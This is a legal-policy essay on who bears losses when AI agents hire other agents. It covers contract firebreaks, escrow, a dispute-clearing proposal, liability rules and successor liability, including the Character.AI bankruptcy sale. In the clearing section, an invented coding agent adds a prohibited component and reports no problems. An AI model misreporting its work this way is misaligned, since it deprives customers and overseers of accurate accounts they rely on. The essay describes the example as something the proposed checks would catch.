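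The authors doubt that this is enough for a long chain, because a user can hardly be expected to audit an agent several handoffs away. They suggest adding "liability firebreaks", points fixed in advance by contract at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Firebreaks would be stricter for irreversible actions, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider, than for drafting a document.

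Suppose agent C, hired to import tyres, hires agent E to prepare the customs papers, and E hires agent F to pay the duty. F sends $200,000 to the wrong account. Under the basic scheme, the freight company claims from C's owner, which claims from E's owner, which claims from F's owner. The terms of any one of their contracts can prevent full recovery. If E's terms limit its liability to $10,000, C's owner must bear the other $190,000 or dispute the limit, and may resist paying the freight company.

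With a firebreak at C, the freight company would deal only with C's owner, whatever E and F had agreed. That is an advantage, but C's owner will want payment for the risk. If each of four later handoffs has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $200,000 loss, the expected loss is about $800. An agent that earns $50 for the job should refuse that risk. The chain then stops, which may be the right result when nobody in it will take responsibility for the work at the price the user is paying.

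The "human principal" in the paper is the user at the top of the chain, but C works for both its owner and the freight company, so the contract would have to specify whom C must ask when it stops. A manager at the freight company may approve the request without knowing anything about E or F. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests stop reading them carefully, and they also warn against putting a person without real control into the chain merely to take the blame. Firebreaks would therefore have to be few, and each request would have to give the manager enough information to make a decision.

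A firebreak does little good if the company behind it can't pay. C's acceptance has value only if it binds C's owner, and if that owner has only $5,000, the freight company can recover at most $5,000 from it. The freight company could then be worse off than under the basic scheme. If it agreed to look only to C's owner, it may have given up contractual claims that would eventually have reached E's or F's owner, who might have been able to pay.

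It would help if the hired agent's side put up money in advance. Tomašev and colleagues propose placing it in escrow, where a third party or a program holds it until the job is finished. The work would count as successful unless the hirer challenged it within a set period. An error found later would hurt the agent's reputation, but the escrow money would no longer be available. A deposit that covers the worst possible loss would also be far too large for most small jobs. Insurance spreads the cost better. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) suggests bonds or insurance for providers of high-risk agents.

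These contracts do not bind an injured outsider. For example, a supplier whose system agent F disables can still sue in negligence. Blycha and colleagues report that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, has left open how such contracts interact with negligence, agency and vicarious liability when several AI agents are involved. Blycha and colleagues consider this the most significant legal question their own proposals leave unresolved.

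### A separate judgment on each handoff

de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, concentrate on a different problem: deciding which link in the chain failed. They propose a neutral system that compares what an agent promised with what it did, then instructs a payment service to release, return or hold money. They call this "clearing", after the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets.

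In one example, a logistics company's main agent, called the orchestrator, has instructions to book cargo space within a fee limit. It passes the search to a broker agent, which passes the booking to a carrier agent. The carrier agent reserves a port slot at a price above the limit, and nobody can cancel the reservation. The port did what it agreed to do, so the company has no complaint against it. Any of the three agents might be to blame.

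Under RAILS, each handoff would create a new obligation signed by the agent giving the work and the agent receiving it. The system would judge each obligation separately and record the outcome against the agents concerned, including whether an agent delegated badly. Responsibility in the freight example would then depend on which agent dropped or ignored the fee limit. The orchestrator would be at fault if it never gave the limit to the broker agent. If the broker agent received the limit but left it out of the carrier agent's instructions, the broker agent would be at fault. The carrier agent would be at fault if it had the limit and ignored it.

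The system also grades evidence by its source. In another invented example, a coding agent fixes a fault for $1,500 but adds a software component the customer had prohibited. The agent reports no problems, and an AI model reviewing the work accepts the report. Because the customer had required stronger evidence than an agent's own report, the system gives that review no weight. An automatic check of the changed files finds the component. The system releases $1,300 of the fee, withholds $200 to cover the cost of removing the component, and holds the agent's $500 deposit until the appeal period ends.

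That is a sensible way to settle disputes between businesses that have joined the same system, but it is less useful if the first agent writes down the wrong obligation. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee does not cover an agent that misunderstands its user and puts the wrong date into the agreement. If agent A mistakenly tells C to buy 300 tyres instead of 30, C's purchase of 300 will pass every check. RAILS would also hold no money of its own. It could order a business to forfeit a deposit, but other institutions would have to cover any loss beyond that, and its findings would not bind anyone who had not joined.

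### Rules for dividing the loss

A court or legislature has to supply the rule for outsiders. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in June 2026, argues that existing doctrines fit poorly when one company's agent chooses another company's agent during a task. American product liability rules for manufacturers that use other firms' components, for example, assume that somebody chose the components in advance. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it does not determine how several companies should share the loss.

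Srinivasan suggests three rules that legislators might adopt. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the whole sum from any company that is partly at fault, and that company can then seek contributions from the others. Under proportional fault, also called *several liability*, each company pays only its own share. Under the third rule, the developer of the orchestrating agent is presumed to bear primary responsibility unless the developer proves otherwise.

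The presumption would let victims sue without first tracing the whole chain. But it falls on the developer of agent A, who may never have heard of agent C, even if the freight company switched off the checks on hiring. The developer could try to prove that the freight company did so, if records of the handoffs exist. A presumption against the deployer might be fairer where the deployer controls whom the agent may hire.

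Another approach is to place the loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Gabison and Xian explain that this is often the provider of an AI agent, because users may be unable to detect a defect or change how the agent works. Zhang and Xu similarly favor giving responsibility to the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. In the freight example, the freight company might be responsible for a missing spending limit, and C's owner for a fault in C's payment tool. This approach creates good incentives, but the parties may need a trial to find out who was best placed to avoid the loss. Gabison and Xian would leave much of the allocation to contracts once the law has made the starting position clear. However, two agents that agree terms in milliseconds are likely to use a standard form, probably one written by the stronger company.

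Legislators have already chosen different rules for different harms. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in state discrimination cases involving certain automated decisions, a 2026 Colorado law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes businesses that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable.

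### How mock jurors divide fault

All these rules except a fixed presumption require someone to judge fault. In the United States a jury often does this, and some jurors may want to blame the AI system, which cannot pay. To test what happens to that blame, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data.

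Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the last round, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, saw the sums on a live calculator and could revise their answers.

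Of the 190 participants who passed a check on both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one case. In the manuscript case, three people first divided the blame the same way, giving 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. When they had to reassign the AI's 15%, one gave all of it to the deployer. Another increased the other shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the deployer's to 30%.

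The researchers call it "leakage" when blame moves from the AI system to the victim or the user. They found it in 71 of 97 answers (73%) when they assumed that the deployer should absorb all of the AI's share. That assumption is debatable, and it counts an answer as leakage even when everyone else's share rises in proportion. When they counted only more than proportional increases, the figure fell to 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that some people actively shift blame towards victims and users.

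In the last round, the researchers tested whether jurors would adjust their findings to get the victim more money. Some participants learned a rule with a sharp threshold, such as denying compensation to a victim who is at least half at fault. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold after people learned of it, compared with 3 of 131 among those who learned rules without one. Across all the threshold rules, the researchers estimated a shift of 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favor, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.6. They recommend joint and several liability for companies and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, since jurors seem unlikely to invent fault merely to make a defendant with money pay.

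The participants answered alone, without discussing the case as a real jury would, and each case involved a single AI system. When an agent is hired from another company, more parties could be blamed. A juror who thinks agent C was 15% to blame might assign that share to C's owner, the freight company, a developer or the supplier who lost money. The study does not show which one jurors would choose.

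### The $200,000 loss when one party cannot pay

Suppose a supplier who did nothing wrong bears the $200,000 loss. A jury assigns 50% of the fault to the freight company for letting agent A hire without checks, 30% to C's owner for a faulty payment tool, and 20% to agent A's developer for a design defect. C's owner then turns out to be insolvent.

Under several liability, the supplier collects $100,000 from the freight company and $40,000 from the developer. It loses the other $60,000. Under joint and several liability, it can collect the full $200,000 from either solvent company. The two would then normally divide the missing $60,000 in proportion to their own fault, which Nguyen and colleagues found to be much more common in American law than an equal split. The freight company's share of it is five-sevenths, or about $42,857, so it pays $142,857 in all, and the developer pays $57,143.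 The results change with the identity of the insolvent party:

| Insolvent party | Supplier receives under several liability | Supplier receives under joint and several liability | Final cost to each solvent party under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight company (50%) | $100,000 | $200,000 | C's owner $120,000; developer $80,000 |
| C's owner (30%) | $140,000 | $200,000 | Freight company $142,857; developer $57,143 |
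| Developer (20%) | $160,000 | $200,000 | Freight company $125,000; C's owner $75,000 |

As a compromise, in some states a defendant can owe the whole sum only if it has at least 51% of the fault. The freight company, at 50%, would then owe $100,000, and the supplier would again recover $140,000 if C's owner were insolvent. If the jury moved one percentage point of fault from C's owner to the freight company, the supplier could recover the whole sum, which is $60,000 more.

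Joint and several liability gives companies a reason to care whether the owners of the agents they hire can pay, even where negligent hiring law does not require them to check. It seems the better rule for an outsider, who had no say in which agents worked together. But it can seem harsh on the developer, which might have to advance $200,000 for a loss that was one-fifth its fault and then try to recover the freight company's share.

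But the rule applies only to companies that were themselves at fault. If the freight company had vetted agent C properly and the developer had made no mistake, only C's owner would be at fault, and the supplier would recover nothing under either rule if that owner were insolvent. To protect the supplier in that case, the law would have to make hirers liable for harm caused by the agents they hire, without proof of fault, or require the owners of those agents to carry insurance.

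## When a new firm inherits an old firm's obligations, and whether the idea carries over to AI

If the freight company sells its business and closes while a supplier has a claim against it, the buyer may have to pay instead. That depends mainly on how the buyer acquired the business.

### The ordinary rule and its exceptions

A buyer can acquire a business in three main ways. In a statutory merger, which follows a procedure in state company law, two companies become one, and the surviving company automatically owes whatever either owed. In a share purchase, the company keeps its debts and only its owners change. In an asset sale, the buyer takes things such as trucks, customer lists and software, and under the ordinary American rule the seller keeps its liabilities.

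Courts traditionally recognise four exceptions to the rule for asset sales:

- *Assumption*: the buyer agreed, in words or by conduct, to take on the liability.
- *De facto merger*: the sale was a merger in substance, though not in form.
- *Mere continuation*: the buyer is really the selling company under a new name.
- *Fraud*: the parties made the transfer to escape the seller's debts.

Some states go further and may hold a buyer liable because it carries on the same enterprise or makes the same line of products.

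The ordinary rule makes businesses easier to sell. Suppose a company owns trucks and software worth $1 million and owes $300,000. A buyer that pays $1 million does the creditors no harm, since the seller now has the money to pay them. If the buyer also had to answer for the seller's debts, including lawsuits that nobody had yet filed, it would offer less or not buy at all. When the chatbot company Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, its banker said that lawsuits and regulatory problems had deterred bidders. Only one of 28 potential buyers had made an offer, and the company could not use it (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). The banker's explanation is plausible, though a banker who wants a court to approve a sale has a reason to stress such difficulties.

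The rule works badly for someone who discovers a loss late. If a company's AI agent corrupts a customer's records in January and the customer notices in August, the seller may already have paid the $1 million to its owners and dissolved. State law sometimes allows a claim against the owners who received the money, but the customer has to find them and sue in time. The exceptions give some of these people a claim against the buyer. But the more readily courts apply the exceptions, the more a cautious buyer will deduct from the price for claims it can't estimate.

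### Taking on obligations by words or conduct

Assumption is the least controversial exception because the buyer has chosen the obligation. The buyer usually does this in an express clause of the sale contract, and can be very selective about which obligations it takes on. When General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, it sold most of its business to a new company, owned mainly by the US Treasury. *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2016), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, calls the companies Old GM and New GM. New GM assumed 15 categories of liability, including those for accidents after the sale and repairs under Old GM's warranties. After negotiations with state attorneys general, it also accepted claims under "lemon laws", which give buyers a remedy if the manufacturer can't fix a faulty car.

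When one firm assumes another's debt, both firms normally owe it. If the buyer of the freight company's business agrees to pay a $30,000 tyre bill, the tyre supplier can still pursue the freight company for payment unless the supplier has agreed to release it.

A buyer can also assume a debt through its conduct. Courts look for signs that it intended to do so, such as a statement to customers that it will honour the seller's obligations. Paying a few of the seller's bills is weaker evidence, because a buyer may do that to keep a useful supplier happy. A buyer who honours old warranties does not necessarily accept liability for old injuries.

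No court seems to have decided what assumption would mean for an AI agent that takes over open contracts and promises, but the law for companies suggests some answers. When the freight company replaces agent A with agent D, the contracts agent A made still belong to the company and bind it. Suppose agent A ordered $40,000 worth of tyres and promised payment within ten days in return for a 5% discount. If agent D pays $38,000 after thirty days because nobody told it about the deadline, the company has broken its contract, even if agent A no longer exists.

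For agent D, assumption therefore concerns which commitments it must carry out, not who owes the money. Assumption would be express if the deployer listed the open orders, promises and restrictions in D's instructions. Implied assumption would depend on D's conduct. If D continues to claim the 5% discount on new orders, the supplier can reasonably expect it to meet the ten-day deadline as well, but D would not thereby have accepted every other arrangement agent A made.

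An agent's conduct could matter more if the freight company sold its business, including agent A, to a rival. The sale contract might leave all the old debts with the seller. But agent A might keep running with its old memory and, the next morning, pay $12,000 of the seller's overdue invoices from the buyer's account. It might also tell a customer in writing that "we" will honour a refund the seller promised.

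A court would have to decide whether the buyer had assumed the seller's debts, even though nobody working for the buyer knew what the agent was doing. The letter might well bind the buyer to that one refund, since the customer had reason to rely on it. The payments seem to be weak evidence that the buyer meant to accept everything else. A careful buyer would avoid this dispute by stopping the agent at the sale and restarting it with a list of the contracts that now concern it.

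### Bankruptcy sales "free and clear"

Even a carefully written contract cannot stop a court from applying the other exceptions. A buyer can get stronger protection if the seller is bankrupt. Section 363(f) of the US Bankruptcy Code allows a sale of property "free and clear of any interest in such property" if at least one of five conditions is met, such as that the holder of the interest consents or that a court could compel the holder to accept money for it. The Code does not define "interest". It clearly includes a lien, which is a creditor's right over a particular asset, such as a mortgage, but some courts have held that it does not include an ordinary claim for damages.

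The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit took the broader view in a case about Trans World Airlines (TWA), which sold its business to American Airlines in 2001 for $742 million. TWA had once put flight attendants on leave as soon as they became pregnant. To settle the resulting sex discrimination lawsuits, it gave 2,053 people an average of 25 travel vouchers each, which most of them saved for retirement. Separately, 29 discrimination charges against TWA were pending with government agencies. The bankruptcy court's sale order barred all these claims against American.

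The appeals court upheld the order. Fuentes (2003) explained for the court in *In re Trans World Airlines, Inc* that the claims were interests in the property because they arose from the assets TWA was selling. If TWA had not invested in an airline, it would not have employed the flight attendants.

The court also had practical reasons. Claims like these rank low in bankruptcy, so letting these claimants sue American would have put them ahead of creditors who ranked above them. American, the only bidder with a valid offer, might have paid less if unknown discrimination claims had come with the business. The sale preserved about 20,000 jobs, and if TWA had been broken up instead, the claims would probably have been worth little or nothing.

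These practical reasons are strong in TWA's case. The argument about assets is weaker, because almost any claim against a company arises in some sense from running its business. That argument would easily cover claims about AI, since someone harmed by a chatbot's advice has a closer connection to the model being sold than a flight attendant had to TWA's aircraft.

Buyers now routinely ask for this protection. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *New Decisions Protecting Purchasers of Assets Under Section 363*, sale orders include standard findings that the buyer would not have bought without it and that the buyer's business is not a continuation of the debtor's. A claimant who later argues mere continuation must therefore contend with a court finding against it, even if customers noticed no change.

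The General Motors litigation shows the limits of such an order. Old GM filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009 and completed the sale on 10 July. In February 2014, New GM began recalling cars because the ignition could switch off while the car was moving, disabling the airbags and power steering. Owners and accident victims sued New GM, which argued that the sale order barred their claims.

The Second Circuit held that an order can bar a claim only if the claim flows from the debtor's ownership of the assets and results from what the debtor did before the bankruptcy. The claimant must also have had some contact or relationship with the debtor by then. The results for four groups of claimants, with rough equivalents for the sale of an AI company, were as follows:

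| Claim against New GM | Did the sale order cover it? | Rough equivalent for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Accident before the sale | Yes | A chatbot harmed a user before the sale |
| Financial loss to the owner of an Old GM car with a hidden defect | Yes | A customer paid the old company for a model with a hidden defect |
| New GM's own wrongful conduct after the sale | No | The buyer misleads users about the model's safety |
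| Loss to someone who bought a used Old GM car after the sale | No | Someone first obtains a copy of the old company's model after the sale |

Even where the order covered a claim, constitutional due process entitled the claimant to a fair chance to object before losing it. A debtor must notify known claimants directly. Published notice, such as an advertisement, is enough only for people whose claims the debtor did not know about and could not have discovered with reasonable diligence. Old GM knew or should have known about the ignition switch, but most of the owners received only published notice.

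The bankruptcy judge thought this had made no difference because he would have approved the sale anyway, the American Bankruptcy Institute reports. The appeals court disagreed and held that enforcing the order against the ignition-switch claims would violate due process, Courthouse News reported. In April 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear New GM's appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *General Motors LLC v. Elliott*. The claimants could now sue, but those who blamed New GM for Old GM's conduct still had to show an ordinary ground for successor liability.

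Direct notice is impossible for someone who has not yet been hurt. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Successor Liability in Section 363 Sales* notes that product liability claims can arise suddenly after the sale, so it is doubtful that a sale order can deal with them. Business Restructuring Review's *Bankruptcy Asset Sale Not So 'Free And Clear' After All* describes *Grumman Olson*, a 2011 decision in which a New York bankruptcy court refused to let an order protect a buyer from some claims of this kind. An AI model with an undiscovered fault could cause the same problem for years after its developer no longer exists.

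### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI's platform lets people talk to AI characters, some of which have posed as therapists or doctors. Several states began investigating the company after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In its Chapter 11 bankruptcy, the company asked to sell its assets free and clear of all claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The case is in Delaware, where the TWA decision binds the bankruptcy court. The sale raises the same questions about what a buyer inherits, even though the characters mostly talk, whereas agents A and D can also spend money.

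After an auction on 1 December 2026, Character.ai selected Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC to buy its platform, brand and AI models. The winning bid was worth more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's post *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company holds. As of 5 December, neither sale had court approval. The hearing was due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sales around 31 December.

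Smirks and Pangs signed its contract on 16 November, when its bid was $10 million in cash, so the final terms may differ. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, the signed version required a court finding that the buyer was not liable for "any user interactions" before the sale closed. It did not commit the buyer to following particular privacy or safety rules afterwards.

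The buyer did expressly assume some obligations. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*, reports that its bid included taking on certain liabilities and 55 listed contracts. For any contract it took over, it would pay "cure costs", the money needed to remedy the old company's defaults. So a supplier whose contract the buyer wanted could expect to be paid what it was owed, while a user with a complaint about an old conversation would have to claim against whatever the bankrupt company had left.

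Adult users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The buyer would therefore acquire the models and the record of past conversations without liability for what the characters had said in them. If a character's advice harmed a user in November 2026, the claim would be against the old company, but if the character gave the same advice in January 2027, the user could sue the new owner for its own conduct, as the General Motors decision suggests. Responsibility for a harm that built up over both months would be hard to divide between the two companies.

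*Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts that when two consumer groups tested the service, a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that whatever the user shared "stays just between you and me". *Moffatt v Air Canada* suggests that a company may have to answer for what its chatbot tells a customer, which here would be the old company. The new owner would be bound only if it assumed the promise, if one of the other exceptions applied despite the sale order, or if privacy law imposed a similar duty.

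State attorneys general have relied mainly on consumer and privacy law. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring Character.AI and its users' data. The company's draft sale contract contained none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). In a later objection, 42 attorneys general argued that state law bars the sale of users' personal information, and that the platform cannot be sold without the safeguards that state chatbot and consumer laws require (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The company has since announced that the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or data.

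If the attorneys general are right about the safeguards, those duties will bind the new owner because it runs a companion chatbot, whether or not it is Character.AI's legal successor. Successor liability matters more when people seek compensation for past harm.

Due process could matter too. According to Hong, the data for sale included internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. A flagged user who received no direct notice of the sale might argue that the company could have identified them as a likely claimant, as Old GM could have identified the owners of its defective cars. The argument would depend on what the scores measured and what notice the company sent.

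### Where the analogy with AI agents is weak

The law applies directly to Character.AI because the seller and the buyer are both companies. The same tests are harder to justify when the freight company replaces agent A with agent D. Agent A is not a legal person, so it never owed the $200,000 and had no debt to pass on. This seems to be a sound objection to using the tests for debts.

But an agent can also have restrictions, an incident history and unfinished duties. The freight company barred agent A from dealing with one supplier. A regulator might order the company not to use A for customs declarations until an outside expert had tested it, and an insurer might exclude from coverage any agent that had caused two losses. If the company then gives A's memory and credentials to D and switches A off, someone has to decide whether the ban, the order and the exclusion apply to D.

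The successor liability tests suggest looking at who controls the two agents, what passed between them, whether the same work continued, and why the company made the change. The tests would only be a guide. A court could also interpret the regulator's order by its wording and purpose, and a well-written order would say whether it covered replacements.

Another objection is that successor liability helps people whose original defendant has disappeared, whereas an AI agent's deployer usually remains. The supplier who lost $200,000 can sue the freight company whether agent A or agent D made the payment. The tests are therefore unnecessary for most claims for money. They could do harm if a court let the company argue that D was a new agent and therefore not its responsibility. A finding that D is not A's successor should never release the deployer from what it already owes.

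The tests become useful when the deployer sells the agent or disappears. Suppose the freight company sells agent A, with its memory and supplier accounts, to a rival for $150,000, distributes the money to its owners and closes. A court could apply the tests to the two companies without a special theory of AI. Agent A would be one of the assets, and its unchanged dealings with the same suppliers would be evidence that the business had continued.

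A claimant also needs a successor with assets. The buyer of a haulage business has trucks, but most AI agents own nothing. Agent A can spend up to $50,000 a month, but that money belongs to the freight company, and a finding that D had succeeded A would not give the claimant a new source of payment. This would change if a legislature adopted the "algorithmic corporation" that Arbel and colleagues propose, because courts could apply successor liability to it as they do to other companies.

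An agent that owns no property can still receive something valuable from its predecessor. If agent D takes over A's reputation score, other companies will trust D because of A's past work, so they should also be able to see A's failures. If the freight company has put up a $5,000 deposit against A's mistakes, the deposit should still cover them after D replaces A.

Agents may also warrant a stricter rule than firms. The ordinary rule protects a buyer who has paid for the assets, and the seller's creditors can claim the price. Agent D pays nothing for A's memory and credentials, so if a restriction on A disappears when D takes over, the people it protected receive nothing in exchange. This suggests a different default when one agent replaces another within the same company. The new agent should inherit the old one's restrictions and incident history unless someone with authority removes them.

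A company that has corrected a fault should be able to ask for the restrictions to be removed. The General Motors decision sensibly suggests that the company should first notify the people the restrictions protect and give them a chance to object.

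## De facto merger and mere continuation: tests that look to ownership

Under two of the four exceptions, de facto merger and mere continuation, a buyer owes the seller's debts because the two firms have in substance merged or were the same firm all along. In many states, this depends heavily on whether the seller's owners own part of the buyer. This test works for companies but is less useful for AI agents, because the company that owns an agent is usually also the one that owes the money.

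### The four factors of a de facto merger

Imagine that one company gives another all its assets in return for the other's shares. It hands the shares to its own shareholders and dissolves, while the buyer pays its suppliers and keeps its staff at their desks. Nobody has filed merger papers, but the result is much the same as if they had. Courts call this a de facto merger, and in New York and Pennsylvania they look for four factors:

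- *Continuity of ownership*: the old firm's owners become part-owners of the new firm, usually because the buyer pays with its own shares.
- *End of the old firm*: it stops its ordinary business and dissolves as soon as it can.
- *Assumption of necessary debts*: the buyer takes on the debts it has to pay to keep the business running.
- *Continuity of operations*: the managers, staff, premises, assets and work stay largely the same.

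An older use of the doctrine protected shareholders. In 1958 Glen Alden, a Pennsylvania coal company, agreed to buy the assets of List Industries, which had interests in cinemas, textiles and property, for 3.6 million new shares. List's shareholders would then own 76.5% of the combined company. Pennsylvania law let shareholders who opposed a merger demand the fair value of their shares in cash. When a Glen Alden shareholder objected, the company argued that the deal was only a purchase of assets. In *Farris v. Glen Alden Corp* (Cohen, 1958), the state's highest court held that it was a merger. Otherwise the shareholder would have had to exchange a stake in a coal company for one in a much larger and more indebted business, and the book value of each share would have fallen from $38 to $21.

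Unlike a shareholder, a creditor such as an unpaid supplier cares little whether the company mines coal or runs cinemas, so long as someone can pay the bill. A judge in *Knapp v. North American Rockwell*, a leading case on claims by injured people, therefore argued that courts should look for somewhat different signs of a merger when the claimant is not a shareholder.

### Knapp and the company that was slow to dissolve

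In October 1969 a machine called a Packomatic caught the hand of Stanley Knapp, who worked for a pie company. The manufacturer, Textile Machine Works, had exchanged nearly all its assets for shares in North American Rockwell 13 months earlier. The contract barred Textile Machine Works from any further business and required it to dissolve as soon as practicable, but it did not dissolve until February 1970. Knapp sued Rockwell in 1971 and Textile Machine Works in 1972, but the second suit was too late.

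Rockwell argued that there had been no merger, because Textile Machine Works had existed for almost 18 months after the deal and had owned valuable Rockwell shares. Earlier cases gave this argument some support. A federal court in Wisconsin, for example, had refused to find a merger where the seller survived for ten months after a sale for cash.

Writing for the federal appeals court in Philadelphia in *Stanley Knapp, Jr., Appellant, v. North American Rockwell Corporation*, Adams (1974) rejected the argument. The court reasoned that Textile Machine Works had been an empty shell and that its slowness to dissolve should not defeat Knapp's claim. The court also considered who could better bear the loss. Neither Knapp nor Rockwell could have prevented the accident, but Rockwell could have taken over the old company's liability insurance, which would have covered the accident. Rockwell did not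 explain why it hadn't. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the machine was defective.

In *Knapp*, the court loosely applied the requirement that the old firm end. It had no need to relax the requirement of common ownership, because Rockwell had paid in shares that went to the old company's shareholders. The decision is therefore weak authority for holding a cash buyer liable, although its reasoning about insurance applies equally to one. The concurring judge, Max Rosenn, came closer to doing without common ownership. He thought it enough that the buyer had acquired a going business with its name and goodwill, and that the seller had distributed to its shareholders what it received and then dissolved.

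### Cargo Partner and the unpaid shipping bill

Chase-Leavitt, a customs broker whose only shareholder was Alison Leavitt, owed about $240,000 to Cargo Partner, another shipping business. In February 2001 Chase-Leavitt agreed to sell all its assets to Albatrans, a third shipping business. Because Albatrans had no customs licence, Chase-Leavitt would keep operating under its own licence as a "profit center" within Albatrans, and Leavitt would stay on as an employee. Albatrans would pay a declining share of the profits over five years, including $250,000 in advance. Cargo Partner sued Albatrans for the debt.

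Albatrans won, even though the business had hardly changed. In *Cargo Partner AG v. Albatrans, Inc*, Sack (2003) wrote for the federal appeals court in New York that the state's de facto merger doctrine makes a buyer liable for the seller's contract debts only if there is continuity of ownership, which he called "the essence of a merger". In a merger, the owners of two firms end up owning together what each group used to own separately, while in a sale one group gives up its property for payment. Leavitt's right to a share of future profits was a form of payment and did not make her a part-owner of Albatrans.

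Cargo Partner relied on two New York decisions that had accepted a de facto merger without all four factors. The court replied that both had involved common ownership. In one, the buyer owned all the seller's shares, and in the other, a parent company owned 20% of the seller and 72% of the buyer.

The court gave the usual defence of the ordinary rule, that creditors can claim the price instead of the assets. It added that if they could also sue the buyer of an insolvent company's assets, they would be better off than without the sale. This argument is persuasive when the buyer pays in cash, but less so when much of the price is a share of profits that may never arrive. In this case, though, the advance Chase-Leavitt received was slightly larger than its debt to Cargo Partner.

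Cargo Partner had chosen to give Chase-Leavitt credit and could have asked for security, while Knapp had made no such choice. That may not explain why *Knapp* and *Cargo Partner* differ, because New York courts have also emphasised ownership in injury cases. *Matter of New York City Asbestos Litig* (Appellate Division, First Department, 2005) concerned a manufacturer that had sold most of its operating assets for $1 million in cash. The old firm had ten shareholders and the new one had three, with none in common. The estate of a man allegedly harmed by asbestos pointed out that some shareholders of the two firms had similar surnames, but the court held that a possible family connection was not continuity of ownership.

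The old manufacturer also still existed, with cash, property and continuing obligations, so it was not a shell like Textile Machine Works. The court refused to find a merger based only on continuity of operations and assumed debts, because that would treat many more asset sales as mergers. Some states impose liability for continuity of operations even without common ownership, but New York's highest court has declined to do so.

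States differ on how much ownership matters. In 2021 Indiana's highest court required common ownership for both de facto merger and continuation, according to Stinson, the law firm that represented the winning buyer. Alito (2006), in *Berg Chilling Systems, Inc. v. Hull Corporation*, found that New Jersey courts gave common ownership less weight and looked mainly to what the parties intended. Applying Pennsylvania law, he treated its absence as creating a strong presumption against the claimant, but still considered the other factors. Pennsylvania cases remain hard to predict. According to the law firm Stradley, a trial court in 2024 held a buyer liable for a waste hauler's unpaid bill, but an appeals court reversed and sent the case back.

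### Mere continuation

A de facto merger joins two businesses, while mere continuation needs only one. In the classic case of mere continuation, as Adams described it, someone forms a new corporation to acquire the assets of an old one, which then ceases to exist. If Alison Leavitt had closed Chase-Leavitt and moved its customers and staff to a new company that she also owned, the new company would have been a mere continuation. Albatrans already had a shipping business, so calling it Chase-Leavitt under another name would be odd. In this sense mere continuation is the narrower exception, although Alito followed other courts in applying the same factors to both.

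A 2025 decision suggests that mere continuation may sometimes be easier to prove. A landlord sued two companies that had bought the assets of its commercial tenant. New York Appellate Digest's *This Breach of Contract Action Was Based Upon a Lease Entered By* (2025) reports that three of five appeal judges allowed the claim to proceed. They considered whether the buyers had taken substantially all the assets, whether the old company had effectively disappeared, and whether its name, its managers or staff, and its business had continued. They did not list common ownership as a factor. The two dissenting judges thought a firm with two buyers could not have a mere continuation. The majority decided only that the landlord had alleged enough to continue, so the case does not show that these factors would be enough at trial.

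Whether the old firm disappeared can still be decisive. In *Haji-Georgi v Wishner* (2026), a patient alleged that a doctor had sexually abused her in 2005 and sued two NYU Langone health organisations as successors to the medical group that had employed him. The Appellate Division, Second Department, dismissed the claim against them, partly because documents showed that the medical group had survived the transaction.

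### The factors applied to AI agents

For an AI agent, the nearest counterpart of a company's shareholders is the person or company that deploys the agent, controls its accounts and keeps what it earns. Ownership of the underlying model would be a poor substitute. One developer may supply the same model to thousands of deployers, and their agents do not succeed one another merely because that developer owns the model. The last column below applies the four factors by analogy:

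| Factor | Between companies | Between AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity of ownership | The old company's shareholders own part of the buyer | The old agent's deployer also runs the new agent, or its owners hold shares in the company that does |
| End of the predecessor | The old company stops trading and dissolves | The old agent stops taking tasks and loses its credentials |
| Assumption of necessary debts | The buyer pays the suppliers it needs | The new agent carries out open orders and promises |
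| Continuity of operations | The same managers and staff do the same work | The new agent has the same memory, tools, accounts and tasks |

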